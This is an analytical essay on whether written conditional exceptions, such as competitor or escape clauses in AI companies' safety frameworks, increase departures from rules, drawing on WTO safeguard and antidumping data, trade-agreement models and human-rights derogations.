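# Do conditional exceptions in AI governance get used more often because they are written down?

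## What is a conditional exception, and how could one tell whether it increases its own use?

A conditional exception is a provision that lets an actor depart from a rule when a stated condition holds, while the rule stays in force. Laws, treaties and company policies contain many of them. In AI governance, a rule might require a company to add certain safeguards, such as tighter security or filters on dangerous requests, to any model it develops whose abilities pass a set threshold, unless a rival has already released a similar model without those safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea of "if-then commitments" for AI companies, suggested a similar exception in a 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Karnofsky wrote that early voluntary commitments could contain an "escape clause" that applies if a developer who does not follow them comes close to building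 more capable models. Without such a clause, careful companies might lose ground to less careful competitors.

Suppose the developer then releases three models without the safeguards and cites the clause each time. The clause may have caused those releases, if the developer would have held all three models back under a policy that didn't mention rivals. Or the developer might have released them anyway, by reading its test results generously, rewriting the policy a week earlier, or secretly breaking its promise. Anyone drafting such a rule would want to know which is true, but the public record of the clause's use looks the same either way.

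### The parts of an exception

The example contains a rule (add the safeguards above the threshold) and a trigger, which is the condition that must hold before anyone may use the exception. Here the trigger is the rival's release, and somebody has to judge whether the rival's model really is similar and really lacks the safeguards. If the developer decides this for itself, the exception is self-judging. The exception may require a procedure, such as a board vote or advance notice to a regulator. Using it may cost money, require substitute safeguards or cause embarrassment. The exception may lapse after a fixed time, and whoever uses it may have to report doing so, in public or to an official.

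The safeguard clause of the World Trade Organization (WTO) has all of these parts, and economists and lawyers have studied it for decades. (In trade law, a "safeguard" is a temporary barrier against imports, which is nearly the opposite of its meaning in AI policy.) The rule is the maximum tariff a country has promised its trading partners. *Why are safeguards needed in a trade agreement?* (Crowley, 2006) describes the other parts. A government may exceed that maximum when rising imports injure a domestic industry or threaten to. The basic time limit is four years, or eight in exceptional circumstances. Once a measure has lasted three years, the exporting countries it hurts may withdraw concessions of equal value, which gives the government a reason to end it before then. Governments investigate before they act, and a WTO committee reports the investigations every year. The importing government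 first decides for itself whether the measure is justified, but other members can challenge that decision before the WTO's dispute body, as they did when the United States imposed emergency steel tariffs in 2002.

A drafter can make one part of an exception strict and leave another loose. A narrow trigger does little to limit use if whoever invokes the exception is also the only one who decides whether the trigger has occurred. If each use is burdensome, brief and public, a broad trigger may do little harm.

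### Other ways out of the same rule

Hage, Waltermann and Arosemena (2020), in *Exceptions in International Law*, offer a usable test for distinguishing exceptions from similar concepts. An exception exists when a case meets every condition of a rule and the rule remains valid but does not take effect.

With a scope exclusion, by contrast, the case never falls under the rule. The international law scholars Bartels and Paddeu (2020) illustrate the difference with killing. A ban on killing people does not cover mosquitoes, so swatting one needs no justification. Killing a person in self-defence does fall under the ban, and is lawful only for a separate reason. Similarly, if a safeguard rule covers only models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, a model trained with less needs no exception.

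Who has to prove what can depend on whether a clause is labelled an exception or a limit on the rule's scope. Typically, a developer that relies on an exception for rivals' releases would have to show that the rival's release took place, whereas a critic who alleges a breach would have to show that the rule covered the model. In *Seven Ways of Escaping a Rule*, Viñuales (2016) lists seven techniques in international law for avoiding a rule, including scope clauses, carve-outs, excuses and derogations (formal, usually temporary suspensions of a duty, which the law allows). He adds that the choice of term can also affect how far a tribunal defers to the state that relies on the technique.

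Drafters can often reach the same result, though, by writing an exception or by narrowing the rule's scope. Finkelstein (2000), in *When the Rule Swallows the Exception*, points out that a criminal code can write self-defence into the definition of murder or set it out separately as a defence. Lawyers also disagree about how to classify existing clauses. Henckels (2020), in *Scope limitation or affirmative defence?*, argues that the exceptions in investment treaties limit the scope of the obligation. This makes uses hard to count. If the developer in the example had written "this rule applies only while no rival has released a similar model without safeguards", nobody would formally invoke an exception, and the number of uses would stay at zero however many models came out without safeguards.

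Reclassification is deciding that a case falls outside the rule, so that no exception is needed. A developer that gets a borderline test result and records the model as below the threshold has reclassified it, honestly or not. Amendment changes the rule for later cases too, as when the developer raises the threshold. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer sees no difference between adding an exception to a rule and changing the rule, while Finkelstein replies that recognising an exception preserves the rule. The dispute matters less for exceptions that drafters write down in advance, because Schauer is worried about exceptions that a decision-maker adds while applying the rule.

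Withdrawal ends the obligation. Helfer, in *Flexibility in International Agreements* (2013), reserves the word "escape" for a state that temporarily suspends some of its duties without leaving the treaty or violating it. A breach occurs when the rule applies, no exception covers the case, and the actor fails to comply.

### Two numbers that can move in opposite directions

Nobody can invoke a clause before it exists, so the count of formal uses starts at zero and can only rise at first. The rise would look the same whether the clause led people to depart from the rule more often or just gave them something to cite for departures they were already making.

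An exception's invocation rate is the number of times it is formally used divided by the number of occasions on which an actor could have used it. This needs to be separated from total departures, which are all the cases in which the actor did not meet the requirement, whether through an exception, a breach, reclassification or a rewritten rule. The invented figures below cover two scenarios. Each follows 100 occasions on which a safeguard rule was inconvenient to a group of developers, first without an exception clause and then with one.

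| Out of 100 occasions | No clause | Clause, world A | Clause, world B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal uses of the exception | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Breaches | 20 | 3 | 18 |
| Reclassifications | 17 | 2 | 15 |
| Cases avoided by rewriting the rule | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| **Total departures** | **40** | **30** | **60** |
| Invocation rate | 0% | 25% | 25% |

The invocation rate rises from zero to 25% in both worlds, but total departures fall by 10 in world A and rise by 20 in world B. The change in total departures is F − S, where F is the number of formal uses and S is the fall in departures by all other routes. In world A, departures by other routes fall from 40 to 5, so S is 35 and the change is 25 − 35 = −10. In world B, they fall only from 40 to 35, so S is 5 and the change is 25 − 5 = +20. With F at 25 in both worlds, whether total departures rise or fall depends on S, and a register of formal uses contains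 no information about S.

S might exceed F if regulators or colleagues stopped tolerating quiet breaches once a lawful exception existed, so that some developers neither used it nor broke the rule.

The pandemic supplied real figures of this kind. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights allows states to derogate from some rights in an emergency, provided that they notify the United Nations. According to the CCPR Centre's *Covid Guidelines*, almost 80 countries officially declared emergencies over COVID-19, and 18 of them sent a notification. At face value, that is an invocation rate of a little under one in four. But the Human Rights Committee (2020), the UN body that monitors the Covenant, had learned that several other states had not notified any derogation, even though their emergency measures seriously affected the Covenant's implementation. A count of notifications omits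 those states, but they belong in total departures, at least where their measures went beyond what the Covenant permits.

The denominator is also uncertain. The Covenant already permits some limits on movement and assembly to protect public health, so not every declared emergency required a derogation. A list of declarations would, however, omit undeclared, de facto emergencies, which an International Law Association report on human rights in emergencies treats as a separate type. Hafner-Burton, Helfer and Fariss's *Emergency and Escape* (2011) addresses part of the problem by using separate global datasets of derogations and states of emergency from 1976 to 2007. Estimating total departures would require a third dataset recording which rights governments actually restricted, regardless of what they had declared.

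Researchers must also choose what to count as one use. Crowley counted trade safeguards in two ways, once treating an investigation into any group of products opened on one day as a single case, and once counting every product separately. Similarly, if a developer cites its rival clause once for a whole family of models, that could count as one use or as one use per model. Departures also differ in seriousness, but a two-week delay in adding a filter and the permanent omission of all security measures would each add one to the total.

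### What else could raise the count

Actors who expect trouble may ask for exceptions. Baccini, Dür and Elsig, in *The Politics of Trade Agreement Design* (2015), examined 587 trade agreements signed between 1945 and 2009 and found that the deeper ones, which commit governments to more, also contain more provisions for temporary relief. One reason they give is that industries that fear foreign competition, if they cannot block an agreement, lobby for ways to soften it. The same industries will presumably want to use those provisions later, so heavy use of a clause may reflect the trouble that led someone to demand it. A second bias runs in the other direction. Baccini and colleagues also found that the more flexible agreements attach more "strings" to the use of their flexibility, which may reduce use where the wish to escape is strongest.

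Users and non-users of a clause can also differ in what they have promised. Kucik and Reinhardt (2008), in *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?*, studied antidumping laws, which let a government put duties on goods that foreign firms sell at unfairly low prices. They found that states with such a law were more likely to join the WTO and accepted tighter limits on their tariffs, even after correcting statistically for the fact that joining also makes states more likely to adopt one. Having the exception may therefore have led states to accept a stricter rule. If so, comparing departures between states with and without an antidumping law does not hold the strictness of the promise constant.

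Stricter rules create more occasions to use an exception. Among 41 mostly developing countries, Crowley found that a tariff cut larger by 4.3 percentage points (one standard deviation) was associated with about 1.9 times as many safeguard investigations between 1995 and 2000. The link was unstable in a wider sample of 62 countries, but reappeared when Crowley excluded steel. Crowley reads this as some support for the view that the safeguard clause made deeper cuts possible. The link would also be expected if the clause had no influence on the cuts, because a country that lowers its tariffs further exposes more industries to imports. Every country in the sample had the same clause available, so its availability cannot explain why some used it more than others. Similarly, an AI company that lowers its capability threshold brings more models under its safeguards, and should therefore expect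 to use its exceptions more often.

Reporting rules can also change how often an exception appears to be used. If a new clause comes with a duty to notify someone, practices that went on quietly for years enter the record. If every state that restricted rights in 2020 had obeyed the duty to notify, the number of derogations would have jumped without any additional restrictions. Abolishing the duty will likewise make use appear to fall.

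### Comparisons that would help

The ideal test would compare the same actors under the same rule with and without the exception. Crowley notes that nobody can observe this for trade safeguards because all existing trade agreements include them, which leaves only less perfect comparisons.

One way to tell is to compare how often an existing exception is used before and after it is changed. If a regulator loosens the conditions for using the exception, or drops the requirement of outside approval, but leaves the underlying rule alone, formal uses can be counted both before and after the change. A new exception has no earlier formal uses to compare against. The weakness of this method is that governments tend to loosen exceptions during crises, which would have increased departures from the rule anyway.

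One check is to compare actors who gain an exception with similar actors whose clause did not change. Suppose total departures fall from 40 to 30 among developers who gain an exception, and from 40 to 24 over the same period among comparable developers who do not. The larger fall in the second group suggests that the exception slowed an improvement that was already happening, even though the first group's figures alone would make the exception look like a success. Comparable developers are hard to find, however, and with only a handful of leading AI companies, a single unusual firm could determine the result.

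Another test compares exceptions that carry light penalties with exceptions that carry heavy ones. In *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, Rosendorff and Milner (2001) argue from a formal model that states will use an escape clause more often when the penalty for using it is smaller, and would use it constantly if there were no penalty. Because the exception is permitted in both cases, this comparison isolates the effect of the penalty but gives only indirect evidence about the effect of permission. It also requires counting departures made by other routes. If uses double under a lighter penalty and breaches fall by the same number, total departures have not increased. In the same model, states that face a severe shock and too heavy a penalty abandon the agreement altogether. They then drop out of the data, so a heavy penalty can appear to have kept states compliant when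 those that most needed the exception have left.

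## Why might permission raise use, and why might it lower it?

An actor thinking of skipping a rule weighs what it would gain against the drawbacks of the way to skip it that has the fewest. A written exception adds a new way to skip the rule, and it can also change the drawbacks of the existing ways. People who expect exceptions to increase departures tend to stress the new option, while those who expect no increase, or a fall, tend to stress the changes to the existing ones.

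### The case for more departures

The simplest argument that writing down an exception raises its use is that permission makes departing from a rule less risky. A company that breaks a safety promise risks a fine, bad press or resignations. If the promise allows the departure, most of that risk goes away. So does much of the stigma, because an employee who would refuse to help break a rule may be willing to help apply its exception. Some people and companies that obeyed only because breaking the rule was too risky or too shameful will now depart from it, and they may do so in good faith.

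Vague wording makes an exception easier to use. Under Bretton Woods, the postwar system of fixed exchange rates, a country could devalue its currency in a "fundamental disequilibrium", a term even economists could not define precisely. Rosendorff and Milner argue that governments therefore invoked it often and that the system achieved little real cooperation, though they give no count. AI companies' safety policies are similarly vague. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), most of them describe pausing development in phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", which let a company decide afterwards how much it promised.

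An exception also gives people something to lobby for. Most models of trade agreements take political pressure on a government as given. *Endogenous Politics and the Design of Trade Institutions* (Buzard, 2020) attributes it to both outside shocks and industry lobbying. Governments first sign an agreement. Then any shock occurs, the lobby decides how much to spend, and the government sets its tariff. The more the lobby spends, the more weight the government gives to the industry's profits, though each extra dollar adds less weight.

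If the agreement permits a higher tariff whenever political pressure is intense enough, the lobby will spend whatever it takes to create that much pressure, provided the extra protection is worth more than the spending. It will do this even if nothing has gone wrong in the industry. The government can then truthfully say that it is under heavy pressure, even though the clause is the reason for that pressure.

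Charging for each use of an exception does not necessarily make its use less common. *Endogenous Politics and the Design of Trade Agreements* (Buzard, 2014) considers a government that must compensate its trading partner whenever it uses an exception clause to raise a tariff. The industry gets all the benefit of the higher tariff while the rest of the economy pays, so the industry's lobby has no reason to hold back. The nearest case in AI law would be an exemption that a ministry grants to a company at the public's expense. A developer that had to pay the fee itself would have a reason to limit how often it used the exemption.

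Buzard uses the lobbying result to explain why WTO safeguards depend on measurable economic facts, such as injury to an industry, rather than on how much the industry complains. A competitor's release of an unguarded AI model is likewise a better trigger than "severe competitive pressure", because a developer cannot easily cause it alone. But someone still has to decide whether the competitor's model is comparable, and the developer's own product teams have a stake in that decision.

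Two of Buzard's assumptions fit AI badly. The first is that only industries that want protection lobby, whereas safety groups and some employees would oppose a developer's use of an exception. The second is that lobbying starts only after the agreement is made. AI companies lobby while legislators are drafting, and they write their own voluntary policies, so they can influence the conditions that allow an exception as well as the pressure to use it.

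### Clauses for when things get weird

One argument for writing emergency exceptions into AI companies' safety policies and model constitutions, the documents that set out how an AI model should behave, draws on the US Constitution. It gives the president some unusual powers for unusual situations, such as the pardon power, which allowed Gerald Ford to spare Richard Nixon from prosecution. AI policies may need similar targeted exceptions because strange situations can arise.

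Critics answer that this argument takes the president's point of view. A president facing strange events wants the freedom to respond, but people designing a system to restrain presidents should be reluctant to grant it, since suspending the law in an emergency is a standard step from democracy to dictatorship. Safety policies and model constitutions are also meant to restrain someone. Strange events in AI are close to certain, so a clause that releases a company from its commitments when they happen will eventually release it altogether.

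The reply is that a pardon is narrow, unlike emergency powers or a competitor clause, which ties a company's safeguards to what its rivals do. The critics disagree because a president can pardon someone without anything unusual having happened, and presidents have used the power to protect friends, relatives and political allies. But they concede that it does less damage than letting a president declare an emergency and gain extra powers.

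Part of the disagreement comes from the word "targeted", which can describe either an exception's trigger or the relief it grants. A pardon has no trigger, but it normally forgives particular people and leaves the criminal law in force for everyone else. A "when things get weird" clause has a trigger that is almost sure to occur and grants unlimited relief. The critics are right about that combination, but their objection is much weaker against a clause that lets a company postpone one named safeguard for two weeks.

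Competitor clauses fall in between. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that some researchers expect these clauses to weaken safety standards across the industry over time. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, shares Karnofsky's concern that inflexible rules could put careful companies at a disadvantage.

### The case for no increase, or a fall

People often read exceptions into promises that do not state any. In the discussion of *responsible scaling policy v3*, a post about Anthropic's safety framework, participants disagreed about what "if-then commitments" originally implied. An early description of the idea said that developers would delay a model if necessary to get safeguards ready in time. One participant found it odd to read this as a promise to delay only if others did too, although another had pointed out that the same description discussed escape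 clauses. If a company would have claimed an unwritten exception anyway, writing it down changes how departures are classified without changing how many there are. It may even help, because outsiders can check whether a stated condition has been met.

A written exception can also lead organisations to disclose departures they would otherwise have hidden, so recorded departures could rise even as actual departures fall. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes "safe harbor" provisions for AI companies, modelled on existing schemes that can offer lower penalties or immunity to organisations that find their own violations through systematic audits, disclose them promptly and correct them. Some serious or bad-faith cases do not qualify. A safe harbour forgives a breach afterwards, whereas an exception authorises a departure in advance, but both make disclosure more attractive relative to concealment.

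A written exception may also make hidden breaches harder to excuse. A company caught secretly breaking a rule can argue that the rule was unworkable in its circumstances. That argument is much weaker if the rule has an exception for exactly those circumstances and the company did not use it.

Trade negotiators tried to use both effects at once. When a government used the escape clause of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's predecessor, exporting countries could demand compensation or retaliate. Governments often preferred "voluntary export restraints", in which they pressed another country to limit its own sales. Rosendorff and Milner report that many GATT officials disliked these restraints and thought the escape clause was underused. In the Uruguay Round, which created the WTO, governments banned the voluntary restraints and introduced the three-year wait before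 exporters may retaliate against an official safeguard. They wanted formal use to rise, so a higher invocation rate would have been a sign of success.

Finally, an exception may lead actors to accept a stricter rule. The political scientist James Fearon argued that the longer states expect a bargain to last, the harder they fight over its terms. Rosendorff and Milner reply that an escape clause makes the terms less final, so states have less reason to fight over them. Suppose an AI company that is offered no exceptions agrees to safeguard only 10 of its next 100 models, and does so. With an exception available, it agrees to safeguard 50 and uses the exception for 15. Departures from the rule rise from 0 to 15, but the number of models with safeguards rises from 10 to 35. This argument fails if a legislature would have imposed the stricter rule anyway.

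### Both arguments in one example

In a hypothetical group of 100 actors, the gains from skipping a rule are spread evenly between 0 and 100. The risk of punishment and the effort of concealment together outweigh any gain below 60, so the 40 actors who would gain more than that break the rule in secret.

Now suppose the rule has an exception that anyone can use, with no check on whether they qualify, and that using it carries a burden of 30 in paperwork and embarrassment. The 40 who were breaking the rule switch to the exception because it is less burdensome. Another 30, who would gain between 30 and 60 by departing from the rule, stop complying and use the exception too. Departures rise from 40 to 70.

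A stricter exception gives a different result. Suppose that 20 of the 100 actors have a genuine claim to it, and that their gains are also spread evenly. Using the exception takes 50 off their gain, while a false claim takes off 90 because somebody checks. The 10 of them who gain more than 50 use the exception. Eight of those would have broken the rule in secret anyway, so the exception adds only two departures. For the other 80 actors, breaking the rule in secret takes off 60, which is still better than lying, and 32 of them do it. In total, 42 actors depart from the rule.

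If the open route also makes hidden breaches harder to excuse, the penalty for them might rise from 60 to 80. Only 16 of the 80 would then break the rule in secret, and total departures would fall to 26.

| | Use the exception | Breach in secret | Total departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exception | 0 | 40 | **40** |
| Unchecked exception costing 30 | 70 | 0 | **70** |
| Checked exception costing 50 | 10 | 32 | **42** |
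| Checked exception, secret breach now costs 80 | 10 | 16 | **26** |

The checked exception has 10 users whether total departures are 42 or 26. With that exception, total departures stay at 40 if the cost of secret breach rises from 60 to only 62.5, a change that would be very hard to observe.

The effect also depends on how well claims are checked. If an actor loses 80 by breaching the rule in secret but only 70 by making a false claim, then 24 of the 80 actors without a genuine claim will lie. There are 34 departures from the rule in total, all recorded as uses of the exception, so the register shows no breaches.

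The example also assumes that the number of genuine claims stays at 20. Suppose instead that all 100 actors could satisfy the trigger, for instance after successful lobbying or under a clause that applies in strange times. At a price of 50, 50 of them would use the exception. Total departures would then be higher than with no exception, however severely the authorities punished lies and secret breaches.

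### Charging for escape

The price of 50 in the example is arbitrary. Rosendorff and Milner's model is about how to choose it well. Two governments trade with each other over many periods. In each period, a government could benefit by raising its tariffs while its partner keeps its promise. The size of this benefit, *B*, depends on how hard domestic industries are pushing for higher tariffs at the time. The government can comply, use the escape clause at a price *k*, or raise tariffs without paying. If it raises them without paying, its partner retaliates in every later period and cooperation ends.

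Let *K* be the highest price a government would pay to stay in the agreement rather than cheat and lose it. If the price *k* is no higher than *K*, the government complies when *B* is smaller than *k*, pays when *B* is larger, and never breaks the agreement. If *k* is higher than *K*, the government never pays, but complies until a severe enough shock leads it to leave.

Suppose future cooperation is worth 50 to a government and breaking the rule this year is worth 70. If the penalty for using the escape clause is 40, escaping yields 70 − 40 + 50 = 80, compared with 70 for cheating and 50 for complying, so the government accepts the penalty and returns to the rule next year. If the penalty is 60, escaping yields only 60, so the government cheats for 70 and the agreement collapses.

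A very low penalty for using an exception keeps an agreement from collapsing but encourages constant use. Rosendorff and Milner show that two identical governments would choose the penalty that gives them the greatest joint benefit, as long as it does not exceed *K*. They cite Europe's Exchange Rate Mechanism, which tied national currencies together, as an example of the danger of too much rigidity. It allowed realignments less and less readily, and Britain and Italy left in 1992.

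In this model, nobody has to judge whether the government's excuse is genuine. The international institution only confirms that the government has paid, and tells the others. This is attractive for AI, where excuses may be hard to check. But *K* falls when actors care less about the future. A developer that believes the next two years will decide the race cares little about its good standing afterwards. To keep that developer in the agreement, the price might have to be so low that the developer would use the exception almost every time.

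Rosendorff and Milner present evidence that governments used the easier routes more. Governments invoked GATT's escape clause 150 times between 1950 and 1994, but its antidumping clause more than 2,000 times after 1970. In the United States, escape-clause petitions never averaged more than 11 a year, while petitions against dumped or subsidised imports averaged as many as 92 a year in the early 1980s.

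Cost is only one possible explanation for this. Wendy Hansen and Thomas Prusa, the economists who compiled the American figures, thought that firms avoided the escape clause because their petitions were less likely to succeed. Rosendorff and Milner reply that governments turned those petitions down because granting them was costly. The figures fit both accounts, and the procedures also have different triggers. Still, the figures suggest that a costly exception can go largely unused while departures from the rules continue by other routes.

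The trade model assumes two identical countries and independent shocks, though Rosendorff and Milner say that shared shocks, such as a worldwide price rise, would not change the central result. In the model, a country tolerates its partner's escape because it may want to escape later itself, and the partner's escape doesn't release it from its own promise in the meantime. A competitor clause creates a different problem, because one developer's escape can satisfy the trigger for the next. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that when one AI lab weakens its safety standards, market incentives push others to follow.

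The governments also negotiate what each must give up to use an exception, and neither can change those terms alone. AI labs, by contrast, design their own voluntary commitments, choose the criteria for judging them and revise them unilaterally, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes one such revision, in which Anthropic turned some of its earlier unilateral commitments into recommendations for the whole industry. A company that can revise its policy this way won't accept a greater burden for using an exception than it would face for changing the policy.

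### Making the user wait

A bar on repeated use of an exception can replace a fee for using it. Bagwell and Staiger (2005), in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, start from the fact that WTO tariff promises are ceilings, so a government may always charge less. They imagine an agreement with a low ceiling for normal times and a higher one for times of strong political pressure, which only the government itself can observe. If claiming the higher ceiling is free, every government that finds the low ceiling inconvenient will do so. The low ceiling then has no effect, and the agreement is no better than one with a single, well-chosen ceiling.

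This result holds only if outsiders cannot verify the pressure and a government using the exception can choose any tariff under the higher ceiling. Bagwell and Staiger therefore consider an exception that sets an exact tariff rather than a ceiling. A government under mild pressure would not want a very high tariff, so it would have less reason to exaggerate the pressure. They also consider payments to the trading partner that rise with the tariff. Sufficiently patient governments could then reach the tariffs that are jointly best for the two countries.

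Their other remedy resembles a rule in the WTO's safeguards agreement. A country that has protected an industry must wait as long as the protection lasted before protecting it again. This gives a government a reason to save the exception for a time when it may need it more.

A simple calculation shows how strong the reason to save an exception for later can be. Suppose an actor's gain from skipping a rule takes a new value each year, with every value between 0 and 100 equally likely. Using the exception carries no penalty, but the actor can't break the rule secretly or use the exception two years in a row. If it cares about future years as much as this one, it does best by using the exception only when its gain exceeds about 27. It then skips the rule in roughly 42% of years, compared with every year if it never had to wait.

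Bagwell and Staiger prove that such a bar makes governments better off than a single ceiling under three fairly narrow conditions: governments must be patient, the higher ceiling must be only slightly above the normal one, and the levels of political pressure must be about equally likely. They are less enthusiastic than Rosendorff and Milner about the WTO reforms. Voluntary export restraints let the exporting country sell at higher prices, which worked like a payment from the importing country. Banning them may therefore have removed a useful cost. Ending compensation for the first three years may also have weakened the incentive to use the clause honestly.

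In their model, political pressure changes independently from one period to the next, so a government that has used its exception can reasonably hope for a calmer period. The pressure on an AI developer may last longer. If it used an exception in spring because a competitor had released a model without safeguards, that model would probably still be on the market in autumn. The developer would then face the same pressure with no exception left, which might push it to breach its policy secretly or rewrite it. And if one release could cause irreversible harm, requiring full safeguards on the next does little to help.

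### Paying to prove the claim

If outsiders can discover the truth at some cost, an agreement can require proof. *Cap and Escape in Trade Agreements* (Beshkar and Bond, 2017) models an agreement that lets a government choose any tariff up to a cap. To go higher, it must pay for an investigation that reveals how much political pressure it is under. The agreement then allows the tariff that is best for both countries together, given that pressure.

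In this model, a government under light pressure sets its tariff below the cap and has room to adjust. Under moderate pressure, it would like to exceed the cap but does not qualify for an investigation. Under severe pressure, it proves its case and is allowed to exceed the cap. Beshkar and Bond find that the best agreement makes this escape harder than the government using it would like, because that government ignores the harm its tariff does to others.

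Beshkar and Bond also find that cheaper verification never calls for a looser cap and generally allows a stricter one. A generous cap and an exception are substitutes, since both give governments room to respond to pressure. Assuming that antidumping laws make verification cheaper, they see support for this in Kucik and Reinhardt's finding that countries with such laws accepted lower tariff limits. They also cite Pelc's finding that sectors with a history of using trade remedies have less slack beneath their caps.

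Governments set tariffs below their caps far more often than they use the safeguard exception to exceed them. In Beshkar and Bond's data on 106 WTO members, governments charged less than their cap on 54% of products in 2007, but opened safeguard cases on 0.39% between 1995 and 2010. Nobody records a tariff below the cap as a departure from the rules. If governments accepted lower caps in return for an easier exception, they would invoke the exception more often even though the rules had become stricter.

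In Beshkar and Bond's model, countries with more power over world prices do more harm to others when they raise tariffs. Up to a point, these countries should therefore have stricter caps and use the escape clause more often, while small countries should have more slack. By analogy, a regulator might set strict thresholds with verified exceptions for the leading AI developers, and looser thresholds for small ones. The leading developers would then invoke exceptions at a higher rate, which would not by itself show that they were less careful.

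Beshkar and Bond assume that an investigation has a fixed cost and always reveals the truth. Neither assumption is safe for AI. If the trigger is a competitor's release, the competitor holds some of the relevant facts, and an auditor with full access to the developer that wants the exception still could not inspect the competitor's safeguards. Real trade investigations are also slow. A developer that must wait months for a finding while the competitor's model is already on sale may decide that rewriting its own policy is quicker.

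## What happened when trade agreements allowed temporary escape?

Since 1947, governments have had several ways to shelter an industry from imports. Negotiators have made some of these easier to use and banned others, and official records show how often governments used several of them.

### The official escape clause

The GATT's escape clause was its Article XIX, and the WTO's Agreement on Safeguards has supplied the detailed rules since 1995. A government can use the clause when imports rise, either absolutely or relative to domestic production, and cause serious injury to a domestic industry. Crowley notes that Article XIX also contained two conditions that governments essentially ignored until 1999. The government must have made a tariff promise on the product, and the surge must follow from "unforeseen developments". WTO appeal judges then began enforcing both conditions, which made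 the trigger stricter even though the wording of Article XIX hadn't changed.

Exporting countries retaliate by raising tariffs on the importing country's goods enough that it loses about as much trade as they did. The three-year wait before they may do so applies only if imports rose in absolute terms. If imports only took a larger share of a shrinking domestic market, exporters don't have to wait.

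If exporting countries win a formal dispute over a safeguard and the measure stays in place, the WTO can also authorise retaliation. This check has weakened because the United States has blocked appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear new appeals since the end of 2019. Some members have agreed to use arbitration instead, but that arrangement binds only the countries that join it.

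### Two other routes to the same protection

An antidumping duty is supposed to deal with a different problem from a safeguard, and it rests on a finding that foreign firms are selling too cheaply. A safeguard amounts to an admission that a domestic industry cannot keep up with fair competition, which is why some trade lawyers call it "honest protectionism". An antidumping duty requires only "material" injury, a lower bar than the "serious" injury required for a safeguard, and it can single out exporters from one country.

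In practice, governments use antidumping duties and safeguards for much the same reasons. Bown and Crowley (2013), in *Self-Enforcing Trade Agreements*, studied the duties that the United States imposed under both laws on imports from 49 countries between 1997 and 2006. An antidumping duty was 35% more likely when recent import growth was one standard deviation higher, even though antidumping law is meant to address prices and import surges are the trigger for safeguards. Duties were also much less likely on products whose imports normally swung up and down. Bown and Crowley see these results as support for a model in which governments raise tariffs temporarily when they are most tempted to abandon the whole agreement.

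An earlier study by Knetter and Prusa, which Crowley reviews, covered Australia, Canada, the European Union and the United States. Antidumping cases rose by 23% when economic growth in the importing country fell by one standard deviation and by 33% when its currency strengthened by one standard deviation, although neither slower growth nor a stronger currency is evidence of unfair pricing.

A government can also raise a tariff without using an exception if it currently charges less than the ceiling it promised. Economists call this gap "binding overhang". A government with a ceiling of 40% that charges 10% can quadruple its tariff without investigating anything or compensating anyone. Crowley points out that in the Uruguay Round many developing countries set ceilings far above their actual tariffs on some products, so they don't need safeguards for those products.

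### How often governments used each route

Governments used the GATT's escape clause (Article XIX) 150 times, or about three times a year. Bown (2002), in *Why are safeguards under the WTO so unpopular?*, rejects the idea that this low rate means governments found their promises easy to keep, because from 1987 to 1994 they imposed more than 700 antidumping measures but only 18 measures under Article XIX.

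The pattern continued under the WTO. The table adds up the yearly totals in the WTO's *Safeguard Initiations by Reporting Member* and *Anti-dumping Initiations by Sector*. It counts investigations, some of which ended without any new duty.

| Period | Safeguard investigations | Antidumping investigations | Antidumping cases per safeguard case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–1999 | 35 | 1,254 | 36 |
| 2000–2004 | 100 | 1,434 | 14 |
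| 2005–2009 | 63 | 1,002 | 16 |
| 2010–2014 | 97 | 1,069 | 11 |
| 2015–2019 | 82 | 1,193 | 15 |

Over the 25 years, antidumping cases outnumbered safeguard cases by about 16 to 1. This ratio somewhat exaggerates the difference, because a single safeguard covers imports from nearly all countries and can replace several antidumping cases.

The yearly numbers of safeguard and antidumping cases have a slightly positive correlation, about 0.2. The correlation would be negative if governments faced a fixed amount of pressure and simply chose between the two. But a recession can increase both at once and hide any switching between them.

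Australia used Article XIX 38 times before 1995, more than any other country. From 1995 to 2023 it opened just four safeguard investigations, according to the WTO, and 381 antidumping investigations, according to the WTO's *Anti-dumping Initiations by Reporting Member*.

Safeguard investigations have recently become more common. *A Sudden Surge of Safeguard Investigations* (2026) counts 4 new investigations in 2022, 12 in 2023, 16 in 2024, 14 in 2025, and 21 in 2026 by June. At that pace, 2026 would beat the record of 34, set in 2002. The WTO (2026) reports that the agenda for its safeguards committee's October meeting had a record 48 items on safeguard actions. Safeguards are still a small share of all trade remedy investigations. WTO monitoring found that governments opened an average of 37.3 trade remedy investigations a month in 2024, or about 450 in the year, and 16 of those were safeguard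 investigations.

The cause of the surge is uncertain. *A Sudden Surge of Safeguard Investigations* names Chinese exports as one likely factor. The collapse of the appeals system may have made safeguards safer to use, but it can't fully explain the surge, because investigations were at their lowest in 2022, more than two years after the collapse.

Governments are also reacting to each other. The Financial Express reported in *Steel import curbs by UK, Canada under WTO scrutiny* that Canada defended its recent limits on steel imports as protection against the effects of American steel tariffs.

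The growing use of safeguards has not replaced other kinds of protection, which have also grown. Import restrictions other than trade remedies, such as ordinary tariff increases, that were introduced since 2009 and are still in force covered 12.6% of world imports in 2024 and 21.3% by the middle of 2026, according to the WTO (2026). Not all of these restrictions break a WTO promise.

### Why a cheaper exception attracted so few of its old users

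The Uruguay Round allows a before-and-after comparison, because negotiators made an existing exception easier to use by adding the three-year wait before retaliation. Formal use rose. Governments imposed 18 safeguard measures in the eight years from 1987 to 1994, and 20 in roughly the first five years of the new rules.

The countries using safeguards changed, though. Australia, Canada, the United States and the European Economic Community (the EU's forerunner) had taken 111 of the 150 measures under Article XIX. The United States took 5 of the 20 new measures, and the other three took none. Thirteen came from countries for which Bown lists no earlier use, including six from India. Those countries may have protected the same industries by other means before 1995, such as the GATT's separate provisions for governments with balance-of-payments problems. If so, some of the increase in safeguards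 replaced earlier protection rather than adding to it.

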